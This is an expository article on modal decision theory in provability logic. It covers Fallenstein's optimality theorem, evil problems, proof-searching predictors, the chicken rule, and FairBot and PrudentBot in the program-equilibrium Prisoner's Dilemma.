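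### Problems in which only the action counts

A problem can easily make a decision theory fail by singling it out. In *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), LessWrong contributor drnickbone describes a predictor that leaves the closed box empty whenever the agent runs timeless decision theory (TDT). drnickbone counts a problem as fair if the reward depends only on what the agent actually chooses, regardless of how it chose.

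Fallenstein's version of this condition compares two agents, whose actions are a₁, …, aₘ and b₁, …, bₘ. A modal decision problem is provably extensional if GL proves, for every outcome j,

(a₁ ↔ b₁) ∧ … ∧ (aₘ ↔ bₘ) → (Pⱼ(a₁, …, aₘ) ↔ Pⱼ(b₁, …, bₘ)).

In words, two agents that take the same action get the same outcome.

If the variables occur only outside □, this formula is a tautology, so the problem qualifies. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs the agent, so the formula for the $1,000,000 outcome is just a₁ and the problem qualifies. The five-and-ten problem also qualifies, and so does a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the universe program calls the agent once for each player.

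Not every modal problem is extensional. *A primer on provability logic* explains that we can replace a formula with an equivalent one even inside □. But that rule requires GL to prove the equivalence, whereas extensionality also covers agents that take the same action without GL proving that they do. Suppose a predictor fills the closed box only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes. An agent that always returns 1 gets the million. An agent that one-boxes if PA is consistent, and two-boxes otherwise, also one-boxes, but PA can't prove that it does, so the box is empty. Because the two agents take the same action but get different outcomes, Fallenstein's theorem doesn't apply to this problem.

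A provably extensional problem amounts to a lookup table from actions to outcomes. Let Pⱼ[i] be the closed formula obtained from Pⱼ by substituting ⊤ for aᵢ and ⊥ for the other variables. This formula is true if an agent that always takes action i gets outcome j. In that case, by extensionality, every other agent that takes action i also gets outcome j, so the table needs only one entry for each action. The entries can still be hard to work out, because Pⱼ[i] may contain □ and may be neither provable nor refutable in PA.

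### A table that PA cannot read

Suppose action 1 pays $10 if PA is consistent and nothing otherwise, while action 2 pays $10 if PA is inconsistent and nothing otherwise. The formula for the $10 outcome is

(a₁ ∧ ¬□⊥) ∨ (a₂ ∧ □⊥).

The variables are outside □, so the problem is provably extensional. Since PA is consistent, action 1 pays $10 and action 2 pays nothing.

Modal UDT asks whether PA proves that action 1 pays $10, then whether action 2 pays $10, then whether action 1 pays nothing, and finally whether action 2 pays nothing. The levels come out as follows:

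| Level | First check that succeeds | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A = 1 → U = 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | A = 2 → U = 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | A = 1 → U = 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 and above | A = 2 → U = 0 | 2 | 0 |

At level 1, for instance, the first check fails because the agent took action 1 at level 0 and got nothing. The second succeeds because the agent has not taken action 2 at any lower level.

The agent takes action 2 and gets nothing, because the only one of the four implications that PA proves is that action 2 pays nothing. An agent that checked action 2 before action 1 would get the $10, but only by luck, since PA proves no more about the table in that case.

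The PA-based agent achieves what Soares and Fallenstein call the best "provably attainable" outcome, which in this problem is the worst one on the list. An agent that searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom ¬□⊥ does better. That theory proves that action 1 pays $10, so the agent's first check succeeds and it gets the $10.

### The optimality theorem

To give the agent an extra axiom φ, we replace each □ψ in its formula with □(φ → ψ), since PA + φ proves ψ exactly when PA proves φ → ψ. If φ is a closed formula of GL, the result is another modal decision theory, which we call UDT(φ).

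Fallenstein's theorem states that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true closed formula φ such that UDT(φ) gets the best outcome any agent can get on that problem.

To prove it, let f(i) be the outcome that action i leads to, and let φ be the conjunction of the formulas P_f(i)[i] for all actions i. This makes φ the true lookup table, written as an axiom. Let j\* be the best outcome in the table and i\* an action that leads to it. Every agent takes one of the actions and gets the outcome listed for it, so no agent gets a better outcome than j\*.

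PA + φ proves A = i\* → U = j\*. If the agent takes i\*, it takes the same action as an agent that always takes i\*, so it gets the same outcome by extensionality, and that outcome is j\* by φ. The agent's search therefore stops at this implication or earlier.

If the search stops earlier, at a proof that some action i leads to some outcome j, the agent takes i. Since φ is true, PA + φ is sound, so the implication is true and the agent gets j. The search runs from the best outcome to the worst, so j is at least as good as j\*. No agent can get a better outcome than j\*, so j is j\*.

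The proof doesn't need to rule out spurious proofs, because it relies only on the implication that the agent acts on.

The result also holds for the version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken step. If PA + φ is sound, that step never returns an action, so the agent goes on to compare the true entries of the table.

### Doing at least as well as a rival

An agent with an axiom that lists the outcome of each action unsurprisingly does well. Paul Christiano suggested a stronger result in a comment to Fallenstein. He proposed comparing modal UDT with a particular rival and asking which axioms modal UDT needs to do as well.

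Let T be any modal decision theory and let φ be a true closed formula. Suppose PA + φ proves that T takes action i on some provably extensional problem and gets outcome j. Then UDT(φ) gets an outcome at least as good as j on the same problem.

Fallenstein's proof is a variation on the earlier one. PA + φ proves that T takes action i and gets j, so by extensionality it proves that any agent taking i gets j. In particular, it proves A = i → U = j for UDT(φ). The search therefore stops at this implication or an earlier one. By soundness, the agent gets the outcome stated in the implication where the search stops, and that outcome is j or better.

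The original theorem follows if we let the rival T be the agent that always takes the best action, i\*. PA alone proves that T takes i\*, so φ only has to specify one entry of the table, the outcome of i\*. The agent doesn't need to know the outcomes of the other actions.

### A consistency axiom is enough

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that the axiom needn't mention the problem at all. A strong enough consistency axiom always suffices.

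The formula ¬□ⁿ⊥, with n boxes in a row, rules out every level below n, so PA + ¬□ⁿ⊥ decides any given closed formula when n is large enough. The lookup table φ is a true closed formula, so PA + ¬□ⁿ⊥ proves it for some n.

Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* describes the closed solutions of modal equations using the formulas □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁿ⊥, each of which holds only at level n. Every closed solution is equivalent to a finite disjunction of these formulas or to the negation of such a disjunction, so its truth value is constant above the highest level in the disjunction. For example, the formula for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem with an impossible best outcome, □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥, is the negation of the formula for level 1.

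We can also find a sufficient n by counting. If the formulas in the table contain k different □-formulas, their values are final by level k, so n = k is enough. Newcomb's problem, the five-and-ten problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies have no □ in their tables when the universe simply runs the agent, so n = 0 is enough and PA needs no extra axiom. The problem about PA's consistency has □⊥ as its only □-formula, so n = 1 is enough, which agrees with the direct calculation. Any larger n also works, because ¬□ⁿ⊥ implies the corresponding axiom for every smaller n.

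A designer can therefore choose a suitable axiom without knowing the table, but needs to know how complicated the table is, and a problem can contain formulas about the agent's own proof system.

### Fair problems on which a theory must lose

drnickbone had already found fair-looking problems that defeat TDT, and the argument carries over to other theories. In the first one, the predictor announces that it has simulated an agent running TDT on this same problem. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if the simulated agent one-boxed and nothing if it two-boxed. The other box contains $1,000 as usual.

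An agent running TDT reasons that it and the simulated agent make the same choice, so it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. Any other agent can work out that the simulated agent one-boxed, take both boxes and get $1,001,000. The predictor never checks which theory the actual agent uses, and everyone who takes both boxes gets the same amount.

PA-based modal UDT has the same difficulty if the predictor simulates PA-based modal UDT. PA proves that the agent does whatever the simulated agent does, so two-boxing with a full box is impossible for this agent. It therefore faces the earlier version of Newcomb's problem, in which the best outcome is impossible, and it one-boxes. But if we add ¬□□⊥ to PA, the resulting system can prove that the *PA-based* agent one-boxes. An agent using this stronger system takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

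Commenters on drnickbone's post disagreed about whether the problem was fair. One argued that anyone can construct a counterexample to a decision theory by writing a scenario that names it, and that this problem merely hides the name inside a simulation. Another replied that the problem meets Yudkowsky's standard for a fair test, which depends only on what an agent does and what the predictor expects it to do. A third thought the agents were not facing the same problem, because every agent except a TDT agent knows it is not the simulated one.

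A further variant answers part of this last objection. The predictor flips a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a causal decision theorist. On average, the TDT agent one-boxes and gets $500,000, while the causal decision theorist two-boxes and gets $501,000. The TDT agent wouldn't do better by two-boxing, since both simulations would then two-box and everyone would get $1,000. The causal decision theorist gets more only because the TDT agent one-boxes, and it would get almost half a million dollars more if it one-boxed too. The commenter's point is that an agent can do the best it can and still get less than another agent.

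Randomising in a way that the universe can't observe, which Christiano suggested as a possible escape, doesn't remove the difficulty. In drnickbone's second problem, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in whichever of ten boxes a TDT agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. Some box must have a probability of at most 10%, so a TDT agent wins at most 10% of the time. It does best by giving every box the same probability, and the money then goes into box 1, where any other agent can find it. With enough boxes, the TDT agent's chance of winning can be as small as we like.

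### The evil problem in provability logic

Fallenstein turned this argument into a theorem that covers every modal decision theory T with at least two actions and two outcomes. The theorem uses an "evil" problem in which an agent gets the second-best outcome if it takes the action T takes on that problem, and the best outcome if it takes any other action.

The construction begins with a comparison between two agents, a and b. Write a ↔ b for the statement that they take the same action:

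F₁(a, b) : ¬(a ↔ b)

F₂(a, b) : a ↔ b

Any further outcomes get the formula ⊥, so they never occur. By the fixed point theorem, there are closed formulas B₁, …, Bₘ such that GL proves

Bᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(F(B, B)) for every action i.

With B fixed, let P(a) be F(a, B). This is the evil problem for T. When T faces it, the resulting equations are the ones that B solves, and their solution is unique, so B is what T does on P. T therefore takes the same action as B and gets the second-best outcome. A different theory that took a different action would have a different B, and would still get the second-best outcome.

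An agent that always takes some other action gets the best outcome. P is also provably extensional, because B contains no variables and a occurs only outside □. So no modal decision theory gets the best available outcome on every provably extensional problem.

This doesn't contradict the optimality theorem, which lets the axiom depend on the problem. Although φ is not enough on the evil problem for UDT(φ), some other axiom is.

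### Beating the evil problem with one more axiom

Let T be PA-based modal UDT with two actions that checks action 1 first. On its own evil problem, T can't get the best outcome, because it can't act differently from itself, and it is certain to get the second-best. It therefore follows the same pattern as in Newcomb's problem with an impossible best outcome, taking action 1 at level 0, action 2 at level 1, and action 1 from level 2 on. T actually takes action 1, so an agent that takes action 2 gets the best outcome.

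Suppose an agent with the extra axiom ¬□⊥ faces this problem and also checks action 1 first. For this agent, a check succeeds at a given level if the implication holds at every lower level other than level 0, which doesn't matter because the axiom is false there.

| Level | PA-based agent | Agent with ¬□⊥ | Outcome for the agent with ¬□⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 | action 1 | second-best |
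| 1 | action 2 | action 1 | best |
| 2 | action 1 | action 1 | second-best |
| 3 and above | action 1 | action 2 | best |

At levels 0 and 1 there is no lower level to consider, so the agent's first check succeeds and it takes action 1. At level 2, only level 1 counts. The agent took action 1 there and got the best outcome, so the first check succeeds again. At level 3, level 2 counts as well. Both agents took action 1 at level 2, so action 1 did not always lead to the best outcome and the first check fails. The agent then checks whether action 2 leads to the best outcome, which succeeds because the agent has not yet taken action 2 at any level that counts. From level 3 on, action 2 leads to the best outcome, so this second check continues to succeed.

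The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets the best outcome. Adding the axiom that PA is consistent is enough to solve the problem that the PA-based agent fails.

This result is a little fortunate, because PA + ¬□⊥ can't prove that the PA-based agent takes action 1. If the agent with the axiom checks action 2 first, it takes action 2 at levels 0 and 1, action 1 at level 2, action 2 at level 3 and action 1 from level 4 on. It then gets the second-best outcome. The stronger axiom ¬□□⊥ works in either order because PA + ¬□□⊥ proves that the PA-based agent takes action 1. The counting rule also gives n = 2, since the formula for the PA-based agent's action contains □⊥ and □□⊥.

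Each stronger agent has its own evil problem. Adding a consistency axiom with n boxes moves the pattern up by n levels, and an agent that checks the actions in the same order can win the new problem if its axiom has n + 1 boxes.

We could add all the axioms ¬□⊥, ¬□□⊥, ¬□□□⊥ and so on at once. Any one proof uses only finitely many of them, but together they settle every closed formula of GL. An agent using this system would get the best outcome on every provably extensional problem that GL can express about provability in PA. It would no longer be a modal decision theory in the original sense, because it checks provability in the larger system. But provability in that system also satisfies the laws of GL, so we can repeat the construction with the new meaning of □ to get an evil problem for this agent too.

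### Does the rival merely know more?

Christiano first thought that problems of this kind involved a computational trick. A rival that exploits a UDT agent's choice has to work out what the agent does before deciding, so it has to think for longer. It is no surprise if an agent that thinks for eleven years does better than one that thinks for ten. On this view, the rival has more information but is no wiser, and the UDT agent could do just as well if someone told it what the rival would do.

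The evil problem for PA-based UDT fits this description fairly well, since one or two consistency axioms provide the missing information. But the agent that always takes action 2 has no information, so it doesn't beat UDT by having more. It wins because the person who picked it as the rival knew which action to choose. Any comparison with every possible agent will include some that are right by luck. Christiano's version of the theorem is more reasonable in this respect, because it counts a rival only if UDT's proof system can prove how well the rival does.

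Christiano then found a harder case, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor simulates a UDT agent that knows its rival two-boxes. If the simulated agent one-boxes, the closed box contains $1,000,000. The actual UDT agent also knows that its rival two-boxes, but if it did the same, the simulated agent would too, and the closed box would be empty. So the UDT agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000, while the rival gets $1,001,000.

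The theorem still holds here because it requires the agent's system to prove the rival's *outcome* as well as its action. That outcome depends on whether the simulated UDT agent one-boxes. In the modal version, the simulated and actual agents use the same axioms and solve the same equations, so the actual agent's system would have to prove that the agent itself one-boxes, which would disprove two-boxing. But a sound system never disproves any of modal UDT's actions when the best outcome on the agent's list is impossible, as $1,001,000 is here. The system therefore can't prove the rival's outcome, and the theorem's requirement isn't met.

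## Predictors and opponents that reason by proof

In a provably extensional problem, the universe can run the agent and use the answer. A predictor that can't run the agent may instead search for a proof of what the agent will do. The outcome then depends on what PA can prove about the agent as well as on what the agent does, so Fallenstein's optimality theorem doesn't apply. Modal UDT still takes a definite action in such problems, but often a bad one.

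### Newcomb's problem with a proof-searching predictor

Suppose the predictor fills the closed box exactly when PA proves that the agent one-boxes. The decision problem is

U = 1,001,000 : A = 2 ∧ □(A = 1)

U = 1,000,000 : A = 1 ∧ □(A = 1)

U = 1,000 : A = 2 ∧ ¬□(A = 1)

U = 0 : A = 1 ∧ ¬□(A = 1).

PA-based modal UDT does much worse here than an agent that always returns 1. If it checks one-boxing before two-boxing, the levels come out as follows:

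| Level | Closed box | First check that succeeds | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | full | A = 1 → U = 1,001,000 | one-box | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | full | A = 2 → U = 1,001,000 | two-box | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | empty | A = 2 → U = 1,001,000 | two-box | 1,000 |
| 3 | empty | A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 | one-box | 0 |
| 4 and above | empty | none | default | 1,000 or 0 |

The box is full at level 1 because the agent one-boxes at level 0. At level 1 the agent two-boxes, so the box is empty at every higher level. By level 3, the agent has one-boxed only once, with a full box, so the check for $1,000,000 succeeds and the agent one-boxes again, this time with an empty box. Each action has now led to two different payoffs, so PA proves no payoff for either, and the agent takes its default action from level 4 on.

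In this variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes its default action. The Haskell program computed this correctly, contradicting a whiteboard proof. If the default is two-boxing, the agent gets $1,000. If the default is one-boxing, it gets nothing, because PA can't prove that it one-boxes.

But that answer depends on the order of the checks. If the agent checks two-boxing first, it two-boxes at levels 0 and 1 and one-boxes from level 2 on. The box is empty from level 1 on, so PA proves that one-boxing yields nothing. PA proves no payoff for two-boxing, because two-boxing yields $1,001,000 at level 0 and $1,000 at level 1. The agent therefore one-boxes and gets nothing, whatever its default is.

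A strong enough consistency axiom always helped in extensional problems, but it doesn't here. If the agent adds ¬□ⁿ⊥ to PA while the predictor keeps using PA, the table moves up by n levels and ends the same way. The agent learns more about the predictor from the extra axiom, but the predictor still can't prove that the agent one-boxes.

### Two problems that no theory can both win

Patrick LaVictoire, who worked out the example with Herreshoff, proved that changing the decision theory can't solve this in general. His proof uses two problems, each with actions a and b and a good and a bad outcome. In the first, the outcome is good if PA proves that the agent takes a. In the second, it is good if PA proves that the agent takes b. An agent that always takes a wins the first problem, and an agent that always takes b wins the second, but no modal decision theory wins both.

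The proof uses only level 0, where every □-formula holds. A modal decision theory refers to the problem only inside □, so its action at level 0 is the same on every problem. If that action is a, then "the agent takes b" is false at level 0, so PA doesn't prove it, and the agent loses the second problem. If the action is b, the agent loses the first.

When modal UDT checks a first, it takes a at every level and so wins the first problem. On the second problem, it takes a at levels 0 and 1 and b from level 2 on. Its actual action is therefore b, which this predictor rewards, but PA can't prove that it takes b.

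LaVictoire's two problems, unlike the evil problem, are the same for every agent and mention no theory. But the predictor rewards agents for what it can prove about them, so a defender of modal UDT could reasonably call the problems unfair. In the second problem, the agent takes the right action and loses because of what it would do if PA were inconsistent.

### Stronger predictors

A predictor with a stronger proof system can ignore the lowest levels. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues write PA+n for PA + ¬□ⁿ⊥, the system that rules out every level below n.

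A commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* noticed that LaVictoire's proof does not work if both predictors use PA+100. The commenter concluded that an agent could then win both problems by taking one action if its proof search succeeds and the other if it fails.

This is wrong for the two problems as LaVictoire stated them. PA+100 rules out levels 0 to 99, so "PA+100 proves that the agent takes a" and "PA+100 proves that the agent takes b" both hold automatically at levels 0 to 100. The outcome is good in both problems at all of these levels, so a modal decision theory can't distinguish the problems and takes the same action in both at level 100. PA+100 doesn't rule out level 100, so one of the predictors fails to find its proof.

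The commenter's agent does work if PA can distinguish the problems in some other way. Suppose the first problem pays $2 or $1 and the second pays €2 or €1. The agent takes action a if PA proves that the payment is in dollars, and action b otherwise. In the euro problem it takes a at level 0 and b from level 1 on. PA can't prove that it takes b, but PA+1 can, so the agent wins both problems against predictors that use PA+1. With N actions and N such problems, PA+1 is still enough if each problem uses a different currency, though the commenter guessed that the predictors would need at least PA+(N − 1).

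*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that a predictor using PA+100 can fail to predict an agent that uses only PA. It refutes both parts of a conjecture by LaVictoire about a version of modal UDT that uses PA+1 for its first proof search, PA+2 for its second, and so on. He expected that if the predictor's system was stronger than all of these, the predictor would be right and the agent would choose the best action given a correct prediction. The counterexamples also work for ordinary modal UDT.

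In the first counterexample, action b yields 5. Action a yields 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes b, and otherwise yields nothing. At levels 0 to 100, PA+100 "proves" everything, so a yields 10. The agent, which checks a first, takes a at all of these levels and at level 101, where a yields nothing. From level 102 on, it takes b and gets 5. PA+100 can't prove that the agent takes b, because the agent takes a at levels 100 and 101. PA+102 can prove it, but if the predictor used PA+102, the problem would change and the agent would switch to b only at level 104.

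The second counterexample reverses the payoffs of a. Action a now pays nothing if PA+100 proves that the agent takes b, and 10 otherwise. Action b still pays 5. To prove that a pays 10, the agent would have to prove that PA+100 does not prove that it takes b. This would imply that PA+100 is consistent, which the agent's own system is too weak to prove. The agent can prove that b pays 5, so it takes b, and PA+100 proves that it does. It gets 5, while an agent that always takes a gets 10.

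In this case a stronger axiom does help the agent win, because it makes the agent's proof system one step stronger than the predictor's. An agent that uses PA+101 for all its searches takes a at levels 0 to 101, because it has no lower ones to consider there. At level 101 the prediction of b fails, a yields 10, and the agent keeps taking a.

### When the agent can simulate the predictor

Being more powerful can also put an agent at a disadvantage. Suppose a predictor with little computing power reasons about a powerful agent that can work out what the predictor will do. The agent then knows whether the closed box is full and treats its contents as settled, so two-boxing always looks $1,000 better. A predictor that deduces this leaves the box empty. Gary Drescher raised this problem, which LessWrong contributors call "agent simulates predictor", and Slepnev wrote about it in 2011.

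*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* distinguishes having stronger axioms from being able to search more proofs. One side has the powerful axioms of ZFC but examines only proofs up to some large length N, while the other has only PA but can search all its proofs. The predictor fills the box if it proves that the agent one-boxes, and the agent uses modal UDT with two-boxing as its default.

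Suppose first that the agent searches for proofs in ZFC. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so it proves that the agent one-boxes if PA proves that it does. ZFC also proves that if the agent one-boxes, PA proves that it does, because the agent stops after a limited number of steps and PA can verify each one. ZFC therefore has a short proof that the box is full exactly when the agent one-boxes. The agent finds no proof of a payoff of $1,001,000, then proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, and one-boxes. PA can verify this computation, so the box is full. The unlimited agent from the first table failed against a PA predictor because PA could not prove what it did.

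If the two systems are exchanged, the agent searches for proofs in PA and the predictor searches in ZFC. The predictor's search is limited, so PA can prove how it ends and whether the box is full. If the box is full, PA proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, and the agent two-boxes. If the box is empty, PA proves that two-boxing yields $1,000 and doesn't prove that any action yields more, so the agent again two-boxes. ZFC has a short proof that the agent two-boxes in either case. The predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

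PA proves that one-boxing yields $0 and does not prove that it yields $1,000,000. One could argue that the agent should perhaps two-box anyway, because PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent and so the agent has no grounds for trusting the predictor. But the agent is treating the prediction as fixed, exactly as causal decision theory would, and so gives up the advantage that proof-based decision theory was supposed to have. The chicken rule doesn't prevent this, because it keeps PA from proving what the agent will do but not from proving what is in the box.

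The failure persists without the length limit. *agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, gives one side an oracle for provability in ZFC and the other an oracle for provability in PA+Π₁. PA+Π₁ adds to PA every true sentence of the form "every number n has property P", where a computer can check P for any given n. One such sentence states that PA is consistent. PA+Π₁ settles what an agent with an ordinary provability oracle does, and ZFC proves that PA+Π₁ is sound. The agent again one-boxes if it has the ZFC oracle and two-boxes if the predictor has it.

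Nesov suggested applying the chicken rule to the predictor's prediction. The agent would first search briefly for a proof that the predictor expects it to one-box, and would two-box if it found one. If the predictor predicts one-boxing only when it has proved that the agent will one-box, and its proofs are sound, this search must fail. The agent would then have no short proof of the prediction while it worked out that one-boxing leads the predictor to fill the box.

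Wei Dai replied that the agent must eventually discover the prediction by simulating the predictor. Nesov answered that the agent should decide before then, as soon as it has proved what the predictor does if the agent one-boxes. Dai also asked how an agent could know which parts of the world to treat as opponents in this way. Nesov had no complete algorithm, and he listed as an open problem proving that his agent one-boxes and that the predictor predicts this.

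*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* adapts the puzzle to two players. A commenter objected that the game is actually Chicken, because a player who is certain that the other will defect does best by cooperating. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always gives a better outcome against a fixed opponent. The comparison with Chicken also fits the original puzzle, since foreseeing the other driver's move doesn't help if that driver is going straight.

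### Two agents that play chicken

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a lone defector gets 3, two identical agents that use the chicken rule cooperate and get 2 each, because PA proves that they make the same move. Two modal UDT agents with different source code also cooperate if they check the actions in the same order, because they then satisfy the same equations.

In March 2013 a LessWrong contributor named Karl pointed out that PA can't prove "if I cooperate, so does the other" when two otherwise identical agents check their actions in different orders. Suppose the first agent checks cooperation first and the second checks defection first. If PA were inconsistent, the chicken rule would make each agent take the action it checks first, so one would cooperate and the other would defect, and PA can't rule this case out.

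For modal UDT, the levels show how much damage this does. C stands for cooperation and D for defection, and the first letter is the first agent's move:

| Level | Both check C first | First checks C first, second checks D first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, C | C, D |
| 1 | D, D | D, D |
| 2 | C, C | D, C |
| 3 | C, C | C, C |
| 4 and above | C, C | each takes its default |

When both agents check cooperation first, they make the same move at every level, and from level 2 on they cooperate because PA proves that cooperating yields 2. In the last column, all four combinations of moves occur by level 3. PA therefore can't prove anything about one agent's move from the other's, so both agents make their default moves. If the default is to defect, each gets 1.

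Slepnev's 2011 agent does no better. If the two agents use different orders, they play (C, D) at level 0, (D, C) at level 1, and (D, D) at level 2. By then, each agent has received 3 for defecting at one level and 1 at another, so PA does not prove an exact payoff for defecting, and both agents give up.

With a single agent in Newcomb's problem, the order of the chicken checks changed the table but not the final choice, but here two agents that differ only in a step that never runs fail to cooperate. One reader suggested letting PA's own list of theorems set the order, so that the agent takes the first action the list rules out. But two agents might go through the theorems in different orders, and they would cooperate only if PA could prove that both orders pick the same action. The reply added that no redesign avoids the underlying difficulty. PA can't prove anything that is false in the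 case where everything is provable, so what the agents do in that case always matters.

The same reader also proposed dropping the chicken rule. The agent would instead look for lower bounds on its payoff, choose the action with the highest bound, and report an error if no bound is highest. This fails because of Löb's theorem. If PA proved that the agent reports an error, it would prove that the agent takes no action, and hence every lower bound for every action. No bound would then be highest, so the agent would report an error. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent reports an error.

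### FairBot and PrudentBot

Programs that can read each other's source code can sometimes cooperate without being identical. But the simplest cooperative program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee independently proposed it in the 1980s. LaVictoire and colleagues mention that Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his in the language of recursion theory, so the two would defect against each other.

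FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. If PA is sound, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable.

Slepnev proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other, though mutual defection might also seem possible, since each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. Let p and q be the statements that the first and second FairBot cooperate. PA proves □p → q and □q → p from their code. A proof of p ∧ q would give proofs of both p and q, so PA proves □(p ∧ q) → p ∧ q, and by Löb's theorem it proves p ∧ q. When FairBot plays against itself, the equation is p ↔ □p. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* identifies this as a Henkin sentence, one that asserts its own provability, the kind of sentence Löb's 1955 paper was about.

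We can treat the levels as rounds of a repeated game. At each level, FairBot cooperates if its opponent has cooperated at every lower level. It therefore starts by cooperating and, once its opponent defects, defects at every later level. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Two FairBots both start by cooperating, so they cooperate at every level.

FairBots also cooperate despite large differences in design. One that uses PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent will cooperate with one that uses PA+1, although the two systems contradict each other. Both systems include PA, which is enough to prove that the two FairBots cooperate.

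Playing against FairBot is equivalent to Newcomb's problem with the proof-searching predictor. FairBot "fills the box" by cooperating if PA proves that the agent cooperates, and the four payoffs come in the same order. Modal UDT therefore behaves as in the first table of this section. It takes its default action, and FairBot defects. Another FairBot playing against FairBot gets 2. Modal UDT fails because it looks for a way to get 3 before it looks for a way to get 2, and so defects at level 1, whereas FairBot looks only for a proof that its opponent cooperates.

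FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, when it could defect and get a payoff of 3. Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting such opponents by describing someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus "cooperated" in the sense that it could have mutated into something worse and didn't, but nobody would infect their friends to repay it.

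Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates if two conditions hold:

1. PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

| Opponent | FairBot's move | PrudentBot's move |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | cooperate | defect |
| DefectBot | defect | defect |
| FairBot | cooperate | cooperate |
| PrudentBot | cooperate | cooperate |

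The second condition needs PA+1 because FairBot and PrudentBot both cooperate with DefectBot at level 0, where PA "proves" that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't rule out level 0, so it can't prove that either program defects against DefectBot, whereas PA+1 can do both. A version of PrudentBot that used PA for both conditions would defect against itself.

PrudentBot also needs a third program to test its opponent on. Suppose a program's choice depends only on what PA proves about its opponent's move against it, and PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot. PA then proves that FairBot cooperates in return, just as it proves that CooperateBot cooperates. The program gets the same information about both opponents, so it must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

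PrudentBot is still not the best program against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that PA proves cooperate with DefectBot. TrollBot therefore defects against PrudentBot, which sensibly defects against DefectBot. More generally, if two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, there is a third that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. It is hard to blame a program for losing to TrollBot, and Barasz and colleagues suggest that one shouldn't expect to meet such an opponent in practice.

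WaitFairBot is a more reasonable opponent that causes a similar problem. It defects at levels 0 to K, and above that it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated at every level from K on. At level K, the opponent has seen only defection, as it would against DefectBot. Any modal agent that really defects against DefectBot does so at every level from some level on, so if K is large enough, it also defects against WaitFairBot at level K, and WaitFairBot never cooperates with it. LaVictoire's two problems defeat an agent similarly, by requiring different actions at a level where the agent can't yet tell the problems apart.

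Cooperation is also easier in the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma than in most games, because there is an obvious outcome to aim for. A comment under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* observed that Löbian cooperation works by favouring one outcome in advance, and reported "no foothold at all" on games with unequal payoffs. Barasz and colleagues list a related open problem. When a game has several outcomes that both players could reasonably aim for, programs like FairBot can enforce an agreement, but they still have to settle on which one.

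## What the agent concludes about actions it does not take

The chicken rule keeps PA from proving that the agent won't take a given action, so PA can't prove a payoff for an action just because the agent won't take it. But PA can still prove payoffs for untaken actions that are wrong by any ordinary standard. Fallenstein found a problem in which PA rules out neither action and proves exactly one payoff for each, but the chicken rule itself causes the agent to reject the better action.

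### The cases in which the agent acts differently

A model of PA is any structure in which PA's axioms hold. The natural numbers are one model, and others also contain elements larger than every natural number. In some of these, an extra element satisfies PA's definition of a code for a proof of 0 = 1, so □⊥ holds even though no such proof exists. PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence holds in every model of PA. The models in which □⊥ holds correspond to level 0 in the evaluation by levels.

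PA proves A = a → U = u when U returns u in every model in which the agent takes a. If the agent doesn't actually take a, all of those models are non-standard, and something must make the agent behave differently in them. According to Fallenstein, this is generally the chicken rule. The agent takes a in these models because, in them, PA proves that it does not take a. In Newcomb's problem with an impossible best outcome, for example, the agent two-boxes only at level 1, because A ≠ 2 counts as provable there. This does no harm, because two-boxing has the same payoff whatever the reason for it.

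Fallenstein's problem makes the payoff depend on the reason. Action 2 pays $5. Action 1 pays $10, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, in which case it pays nothing:

U = 10 : A = 1 ∧ ¬□(A ≠ 1)

U = 5 : A = 2

U = 0 : A = 1 ∧ □(A ≠ 1)

If PA is sound, nobody ever meets the last condition, since PA can't prove that an agent avoids an action it in fact takes. Everyone who takes action 1 gets $10. PA-based modal UDT nevertheless takes action 2:

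| Level | First check that succeeds | Action | Does □(A ≠ 1) hold? | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A = 1 → U = 10 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| 1 | A = 2 → U = 10 | 2 | no | 5 |
| 2 and above | A = 2 → U = 5 | 2 | no | 5 |

The agent takes action 1 only at level 0, where everything counts as provable, including A ≠ 1. Its payoff there is 0, so PA proves A = 1 → U = 0. Checking action 2 first doesn't help, because the agent then takes action 2 at level 0, action 1 at level 1 (for a payoff of 0), and action 2 from level 2 on.

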